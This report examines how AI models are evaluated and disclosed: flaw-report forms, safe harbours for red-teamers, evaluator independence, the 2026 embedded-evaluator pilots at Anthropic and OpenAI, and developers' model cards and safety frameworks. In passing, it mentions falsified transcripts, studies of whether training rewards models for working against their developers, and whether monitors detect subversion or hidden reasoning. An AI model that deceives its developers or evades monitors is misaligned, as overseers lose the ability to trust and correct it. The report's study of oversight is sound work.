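| System | Model A, version of 1 September 2026, through the developer's API with default settings |
| Flaw | Reads the day as the month in dates from British emails |
| Expected behaviour | "4/3/2026" from a sender in London means 4 March |
| Steps to reproduce | Give the model each of the 60 attached emails once and ask for the delivery date |
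| Result | 18 of 60 wrong (30%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 43%) |
| Comparison | None of 60 wrong when the emails spell out the month |
| Other systems | Model B, from another developer: 9 of 60 wrong. A calendar app built on Model A: 5 of 20 wrong |
| Has it caused harm? | Not as far as the finder knows |
| Could someone exploit it? | Unlikely |
| Does it involve child sexual abuse material? | No |
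| Severity | Low; people may miss deliveries |
| Evidence | All emails and answers, with times and session numbers |
| Recipients | Both developers, the app's maker and a public flaw database |
| Publication | In full after 30 days |

Developers told the *FLARE-AI* team that to fix a flaw effectively, they need to know the model's version, how it was accessed, and the location, which determines the local laws that apply. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. A comparison that suggests the model can find a date but misreads its format is useful because the app's maker can immediately tell the model which format to expect, without waiting for the developer to retrain it.

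The list includes no government agency because the flaw does not threaten public safety. If the flaw let users get instructions for making a virus, the finder should tell the developers and a suitable agency first and leave the working prompt out of any public database.

Several organisations have agreed to connect to *FLARE-AI*, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form also cannot make a developer act on a report.

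### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Possessing child sexual abuse material can be illegal even when a model generated it, so a researcher could break the law by attaching it to a report as evidence. The *FLARE-AI* form stops such reports and directs the researcher to the proper authorities. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests leaving hazardous details about chemical and biological risks out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The report would then include a statement from that body. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose publishing a redacted audit report and giving the full one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. Public readers cannot check the withheld evidence under either arrangement, so its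 value to them depends on the outside body's independence and competence.

Independent researchers often have no such body to turn to. The 2024 safe-harbour paper reports that some share sensitive findings only with close contacts because they do not know what they are allowed to publish. That keeps the details from attackers, but also from developers and firms that could act on them.

### What an evaluation report has to state

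A flaw report covers one fault, while an evaluation report must also let readers judge the tests that found nothing. It should therefore state:

- the exact version of the model and which safeguards were on
- what access, time and computing power the evaluator had
- how the evaluator tried to get the model's best performance, including prompts, tools and the number of attempts
- how many tasks there were, who or what marked them, and how any cheating counted
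- the uncertainty of the results, and how people or other models did on the same tasks
- what the evaluator did not test
- what the developer or evaluator removed before publication, and whether it affects the conclusions.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that reports also state who the evaluators are, how they were chosen and paid, and what changes to the model would make the result out of date. It scores 20 reports on leading models, published from 2023 to early 2025, on nine such elements, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators tested (1.25), and much lower for access and resources (0.35) and how evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15).

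Seven of the 20 reports came from outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's institute. These reports scored just under 1.0 on average, compared with 0.8 for the developers' reports. But all seven scored zero on disclosing how the evaluators were chosen and paid, which readers need to know to judge their independence. The scores measure only how much a report discloses, so a poor evaluation could score well if it was fully reported.

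STREAM is more detailed but covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by three of STREAM's designers (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), applies it to developers' reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best-reported test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. No report gave an example question, fully described elicitation or specified a result that would have disproved its conclusions.

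These omissions can change how a reader understands the results. The o3 report gave both o3 and the older o1 a score of 59% on a virology laboratory troubleshooting test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which designed the test, required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. Still, a report has to describe the test format, because the format can affect whether a newer model appears to have improved.

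The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison favors the model.

Reed and colleagues chose these three reports because they were unusually detailed, so the results probably overstate how well developers reported at the time. The results also cannot show whether STREAM has improved reporting, because all three reports predate it.

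### The legal risk to researchers

An independent researcher may break a company's rules just by looking for a flaw. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of this work, including attempts to get past safeguards. A company can close the researcher's account, which may also end their other research on its models. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied protected works.

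In the United States, a company might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections. It is unclear how far either law covers adversarial tests of models. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the computer-fraud law. But HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A test for bias, for example, may not count as security research.

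The paper proposes that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer tries not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers an independent review of requests for access, and restores accounts it has suspended by mistake. The developer should not decide alone whether research is in good faith, since it could then withdraw protection from research it dislikes. Developers cannot protect anyone from criminal charges, so the paper recommends that governments clarify the rules on such charges.

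### Who has adopted safe harbours

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 paper, although the exact scope remained unclear. At the time, Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research and reserved the right to decide what counted as good faith. IBM (2025) also has a safe harbour, but its wording covers security research.

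In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and support them if someone else sues them. The announcement named no adopters, though it listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer.

The promise covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A researcher who tests an app built on another company's model may therefore need protection from both companies, and one who tests whether a flaw affects five developers' models may need it from all five.

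### Could a safe harbour shelter misuse?

A criminal caught extracting dangerous instructions could claim to be a researcher. Supporters of legal protection for researchers reply that the protection depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold the instructions or used them to harm others would break the rules and lose the protection. HackerOne, for example, excludes extortion and advises researchers to ask before doing anything borderline.

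This is a good answer for legal protection, because a breach of contract claim is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime. It is less convincing for protecting accounts, because a developer has to decide quickly whether to block a user, and a researcher's prompts can look the same as an attacker's. If the developer waits for proof of bad intent, the attacker may already have what they wanted.

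Under one proposal, universities and nonprofits would vouch for researchers, who would use traceable accounts, and the institutions would be responsible for any misuse. This would help a developer tell researchers from attackers, but it could exclude skilled people without an institution. They could still use the appeals process, which lets a developer suspend an account first and restore it after a review. Brundage and colleagues would protect only researchers and auditors who follow established good practice, and would word the protection so that victims of real harm can still hold someone liable.

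## Can an evaluator be independent of the company it examines?

Researchers who work without a developer's permission choose their own questions but see little more than the public does. Evaluators invited by the developer can see far more, but mostly on the developer's terms, so the developer can partly shape what they publish even when the evaluators are completely honest.

### How a developer can influence the result

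Payment is the most familiar problem, since an evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason not to upset them. Some nonprofits refuse such fees. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment for its project at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Such support is a weaker incentive than a fee, but it still matters if the evaluator could not afford to run the tests itself.

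The developer usually picks the evaluator, which can bias the results even if no money changes hands and nobody lies, because some evaluators are more lenient than others. If leniency follows a bell curve and the developer knows every evaluator's record, the most lenient of three will on average be 0.85 standard deviations more lenient than a typical evaluator, and the most lenient of ten will be 1.54 standard deviations more lenient. Choosing at random would reduce the average difference to zero.

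A developer may also influence which of the evaluator's staff work on a project. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who joins the project, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These are reasonable grounds, but outsiders cannot easily check how OpenAI applies them.

Limits on scope, time and access can prevent evaluators from making a finding at all, as when OpenAI's safeguards fell outside the Hugging Face investigation. Control over publication can hide findings they have already made. Suppose evaluators finish ten reviews, five of them unfavourable, and the developer approves all the favourable reports but only two of the others. Readers then see seven reports, of which 71% are favourable, and cannot know that the true share was half.

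The prospect of being invited back is probably the hardest influence to detect. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review of an Anthropic report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Transluce expects deeper access at OpenAI in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. A harsh report might put either prospect at risk, and believing that it might is enough to influence an evaluator. METR's researchers had a similar worry while drafting the Hugging Face report.

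### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on whether such incentives distort audits comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

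The trial covered 473 factories, and the researchers assigned about half of them at random to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the repeated ones.

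The other factories kept the old system. Engineers repeated measurements there too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, but the true share was 59% according to the repeated measurements. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors.

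The new system also led factories to cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories outside it, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial did not measure how much each contributed. Random assignment and payment from a central fund removed the reason to please the factory, while repeated measurements made lying risky. A reform that copied only the central fund might achieve much less.

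### How far the Gujarat result carries over

The trial is strong evidence that auditors who depend on the companies they audit may report what those companies want, but much weaker evidence about the size of the problem in AI. The Gujarat auditors misreported physical quantities, and there is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators invent results. AI evaluators are more likely to distort their findings in subtler ways, such as describing a worrying result mildly or deciding not to ask for an awkward document.

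An evaluator that takes no fees would not have the Gujarat auditors' main motive, but it may have a similar one. A group that specialises in unreleased models needs access to them, so losing a developer's goodwill could hurt it much as losing a client hurts an accountant.

Repeating a sample of the measurements would be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could rerun some of the first one's tests on the same checkpoint, with the same tools and limits. The comparison would be less clear than in Gujarat, because a model's results vary from run to run and evaluators may reasonably disagree about what counts as a failure, but it would still expose a large discrepancy. If a test needs the developer's permission, the developer would have to give it to both evaluators.

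Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could do much the same job, but there are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations, and many are specialised. A biosecurity group cannot stand in for an interpretability lab. A public body could assign evaluators at random within each speciality, but some specialities might have only two or three candidates, all of whom had worked with the developer before.

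Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories, so they had a reason to respond to honest reports. Better reports on AI models would have less effect if nobody with power over the developer acted on them.

### The terms of the 2026 pilots

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and then OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its terms on October 15 and OpenAI on November 16. The table combines terms published by Transluce with those reported by CNA, thezvi, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

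| Arrangement | Access | Duration and payment | Contact with staff | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tier 1 (SecureBio) | Enough for one narrow investigation | Not reported | Not reported | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, tier 2 | More information than tier 1 | Not reported | Not reported | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Anthropic, tier 3 (six METR staff) | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Not reported | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories, which METR can publicly challenge |
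| OpenAI: Apollo Research (six staff) | Code, data, training records and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | Four months; payment not reported | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence; what staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| OpenAI: METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one very large training run | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
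| OpenAI: Transluce | A handful of models, with their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December; no payment | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, to analyse training runs | Not reported | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Will publish findings as the work goes on; OpenAI can redact confidential information |

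METR has also preliminarily agreed with OpenAI on a second project, the monitor assessment.

### Anthropic's terms and its reasons for them

Anthropic's top tier gives METR a good deal of independence once work has begun. METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices even if Anthropic dislikes them. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. Readers still wouldn't see the missing evidence, but the public objection would make an excessive redaction embarrassing for Anthropic.

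Anthropic and OpenAI both initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic became more open during the talks. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose the limits on their access.

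Anthropic still limits what evaluators can see, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It says that some information would help people with bad intentions, and that details of training or computing power are commercial secrets. It withholds the models' architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, although it says it generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it. The six METR staff's colleagues at METR cannot see their work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

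These precautions deal with a real risk, but they also make it harder for anyone else at METR to check the team's conclusions. The architecture can also matter to safety. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, an evaluator would want to know before relying on the written reasoning.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to financial regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners are more independent, mainly because a bank cannot choose its examiner or decide whether to have one, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. SecureBio also lacks the freedom to publish without approval. Readers of a report from the lowest tier should want to know how many other reviews at that tier remain unpublished.

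### Is OpenAI's access "employee-like"?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI's terms fall short of that. Transluce, which had reason to present its new agreement favourably, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more access as the work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Much of the criticism concerns conversations with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She points out that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which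 would probably deter an employee with a complaint about management.

Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks. But what people say may be the only evidence of some aspects of a company's conduct, such as whether a manager ignored a warning. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose this and explain how it limits its conclusions.

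METR's project is also narrow in scope. Mother Jones notes that OpenAI itself describes it as less expansive than METR's October proposal, in which METR requested access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each evaluator. The magazine has a conflict of interest of its own, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its main criticisms match what the evaluators have published.

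In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this type of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It said that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, argued that the evaluators get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims.

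Her argument has some force. Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and training records and checkpoints are more useful for that than a general tour of the company. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold information from Apollo, or redact its report, merely because the content is unfavourable. But an evaluator with a fixed list of materials is poorly placed to find a problem that neither side expected. The Hugging Face investigators discovered the falsified transcripts only after OpenAI widened their access.

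Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about that model. This restriction matters more than the dispute over the word "employee", because the public will learn nothing from this project about the models that outsiders can examine least. Transluce's complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee if talks with OpenAI's executives fail. Giving the evidence to a committee with authority over the company is better than leaving it with the research team, but it does not help a firm deciding whether to build on OpenAI's models.

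### What evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out what the companies' terms should contain. More than 100 people had signed it before either company announced its terms, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Transluce's chief executive and staff from METR and SecureBio also signed, and all three organisations benefit from the access demanded in the letter.

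The letter calls for several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and the freedom to disagree in public. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to do this. The signatories also want evaluators to have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders. METR's access at Anthropic comes fairly close, but it excludes model architecture, which those exceptions don't cover. None of OpenAI's four arrangements appears to meet the condition.

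The letter would allow only temporary redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. But OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information", which could cover nearly anything an evaluator learns inside a company. The ban on results about internal-only models is even harder to reconcile with the letter.

The forum also publishes AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to adopt. The longer projects easily meet its guideline of at least 20 business days. Transluce's six weeks contain 30 weekdays, including Christmas and New Year, and Apollo's four months contain more than 80. Transluce will use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI. Outside reports have often omitted such conditions, although disclosing a restriction does not remove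 it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. An evaluator on a six-week project can examine OpenAI's current tests, but cannot show whether OpenAI keeps using them when a release is running late.

### Evaluators with other business

The letter's signatories also want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company they examine. Anthropic's work with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is hard to reconcile with this condition, because Anthropic has also announced a partnership with Accenture and Amazon's cloud business to build AI products for companies. According to CNA, the planned work with Faculty includes model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended.

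If Accenture earns money from products built on Claude, a report that Claude is unsafe could reduce its sales. Faculty's staff may be scrupulous, and separating them from Accenture's sales teams would help, but the parent company would still gain from a favourable report. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Whether Accenture meets the second requirement depends on how much of its business comes from Anthropic. The letter does not define "significant" either, so Anthropic and its critics could both claim to be applying the rule.

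Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is also open to question. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve training, and to thezvi this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but a company that OpenAI has wanted to buy, and might want to buy again, is not the best judge of OpenAI's safety. Goodfire may be very useful for finding faults in a training run, but that is a different service from giving outsiders a conclusion they can rely on.

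### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

An evaluator inside a company also depends on staff to explain how things work, but the letter's protection against retaliation covers only evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

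OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on October 9, it said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone, including these three, for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier Wall Street Journal report, in which unnamed sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

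The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, and gave no details of what he had said or when. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added that talking to METR was his job. He believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three wrote in a joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing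 material.

The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation's findings, possibly for legitimate privacy and security reasons, and the researchers would naturally reject an accusation that could damage their careers. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR in November, although the work is narrower than METR wanted.

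The dismissals can affect outside evaluations whichever account is true. The three said that OpenAI's communication about their case had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. An employee who hears that someone was fired over contact with an evaluator, but doesn't know what that person did wrong, has good reason to say as little as possible. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both the company's secrets and the employees. Lists of approved contacts provide some of this protection, but they let the company decide whom evaluators hear from.

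### What the evaluators have found so far

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of development had about doubled in a year is the most prominent result so far from this deeper access. It worried people who fear that AI will soon build its successors without human help, and NPR cites it as an example of what outside evaluators can reveal. It is a weaker test of independence, because Anthropic supplied the evidence and a finding of rapid progress can attract investors as well as alarm regulators.

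An episode from before METR's staff moved in is a better test of independence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in one of Anthropic's risk reports and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and the lack of detail in its questions, and thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any of its evaluators, so the harsh criticism evidently did not lead Anthropic to exclude it. That is encouraging, but METR is well known and dropping it would have attracted attention, so a smaller evaluator could not count on the same treatment.

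SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Apollo plans two reports on its work at OpenAI, one on what training rewards and another on tests, internal use and whether monitors would detect subversion. Transluce's six weeks end in about mid-January 2027. Transluce has promised to list the access it requested and what OpenAI declined, so readers can judge whether the refusals affected its conclusions.

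## What do developers disclose by choice, and what do they leave out?

Few models get an outside review as deep as those now under way at Anthropic and OpenAI, so most of what a firm can learn about a model comes from the company that made it. Developers publish four main kinds of document:

| Document | What it covers | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | One model's intended uses, training data, test results and known limits | At release |
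| System card | A model and its safeguards, including tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour | At the release of a major model |
| Risk report | The developer's assessment of the overall risk from its models, including those it uses internally | Periodically |
| Safety framework | What the developer promises to do if a model becomes dangerous | Once, with later revisions |

Laws have begun to require some of this material, but developers still choose most of the contents.

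In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document stating what a model was for, what data it was trained on, and how well it worked for different groups of people. Model cards have since become much longer, and their subject has shifted. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it described the model's risks at length but withheld its size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes the long analysis of the model's internals described earlier. A firm may now learn more about whether a model might deceive its developer than about what the model was trained on.

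For a firm that builds products, a good card would give the exact version tested, the languages and subjects in the training data, and the error rates for different tasks and users. It would also include the safeguards that apply when customers use the API and the changes since the previous version.

### What a firm can learn from one card

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports that factual claims by the model's reasoning version contained errors 65% less often than those by its predecessor, o3. OpenAI measured this on prompts typical of ChatGPT, with web search turned on. A law firm with an assistant built on o3 could reasonably expect fewer factual errors after switching to GPT-5, but it can't assume the same improvement if the assistant reads contracts without web access.

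The card describes the training data only in general terms, as public material from the internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provided or generated. The law firm cannot tell from this how much Scottish property law the model was trained on.

The card also draws on outside tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, compiled a table of what eight developers disclosed about such tests of their 2025 models. The table lists nine organisations that tested GPT-5, including METR, SecureBio, two government institutes and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. The longest continuous access before release was between two and three weeks. OpenAI and the evaluators agree on the excerpts, but OpenAI has the final say on what goes into its system cards.

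Other developers disclosed less. Google said that outside organisations had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not name them, and its own staff rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4 but did not name the testers either. The institute found no mention of outside testing for the models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Customers have no way to know whether these companies arranged tests without disclosing them.

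### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Before then, Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google had begun selling API access before the card appeared, so firms could already build on the model.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and therefore would not get one. This explanation is reasonable if a card is mainly meant to warn of new dangerous abilities, since OpenAI had more capable models. But customers also need to know about a model's faults, and a less capable model can have faults of its own. GPT-4.1 was at first available only through the API, so its first customers were developers, who most needed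 that information.

Both explanations relied on a category the developer defined. A voluntary promise to publish a card for every "major" or "generally available" model lets the developer decide which models count.

### How open are developers?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index. The researchers gathered the information on the other six with help from AI agents and checked each item by hand.

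The average score was 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. Most published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot rule out that a model scored higher because it had seen the questions in training. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that a firm buying an AI tool often cannot find out how the supplier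 monitors problems after release.

Developers that publish a model's weights may still disclose little else. Two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 for transparency, but three more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy, although three companies are too few to establish that.

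The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers. The new companies don't explain the whole fall, because OpenAI's score dropped by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. The stricter indicators could account for part of those drops. Individual items provide the clearest evidence of a real decline. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

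A high score shows that a developer is open, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. A developer can earn the point for publishing its risk tests even if the model fails them all. IBM's customers can learn a lot about its model, but they still have to judge from the results whether it is good enough for their purpose.

### How firm are the promises?

Safety frameworks describe future conduct, so they need to be measured differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

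Low scores are partly to be expected, because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so much of the shortfall is in things that at least one competitor has already promised to do. The gap was largest for governance. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, though companies in other industries have had such executives for years.

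The wording of many promises also makes them hard to check. Developers often write that they "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", even for decisions as important as pausing development. Some define acceptable risk by comparison with their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without anyone breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. Their scores measure what developers wrote, and a company may do more or less than that.

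The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses both what companies disclose and how they act. For the July 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. It used public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. Each company's overall grade is the average of its grades in the six areas.

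Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Openness and safety were only loosely related in the grades for individual areas. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for its preparations to control future, much more powerful systems. Meta scored slightly higher than the Chinese developer Z.ai on information sharing (D+ against D) but lower on current harms (D− against C−), an area that relies heavily on safety benchmarks.

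The Future of Life Institute's own views affect what it counts as good conduct. One information-sharing indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. More seriously, the institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true, so a developer could raise its grade by exaggerating the quality of its testing.

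The same index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. A customer who chose a supplier for its promises would therefore also have to check whether those promises still apply.

### Which harms get reported?

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 180 developer release reports with more than 180 evaluations published after release. Developers reported little about social harms, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact declined over time. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously.

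Outsiders could not fill every gap, because only the developer can say with authority where its data came from or what a training run cost. In interviews, developers said such disclosures were often a low priority unless they helped sell the product or the law required them.

### Why silence can pay

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, sellers will voluntarily disclose nearly all their bad news. Suppose every developer has tested its model and received a safety score, with all scores from 0 to 100 equally likely. Buyers know this and pay according to the score they expect. If no developer published its score, buyers would value each model as if it had scored 50, so developers with scores above 50 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then know that the remaining developers averaged only 25, so those with scores above 25 would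 publish too. This would continue until only a developer with a score of zero had nothing to gain by publishing.

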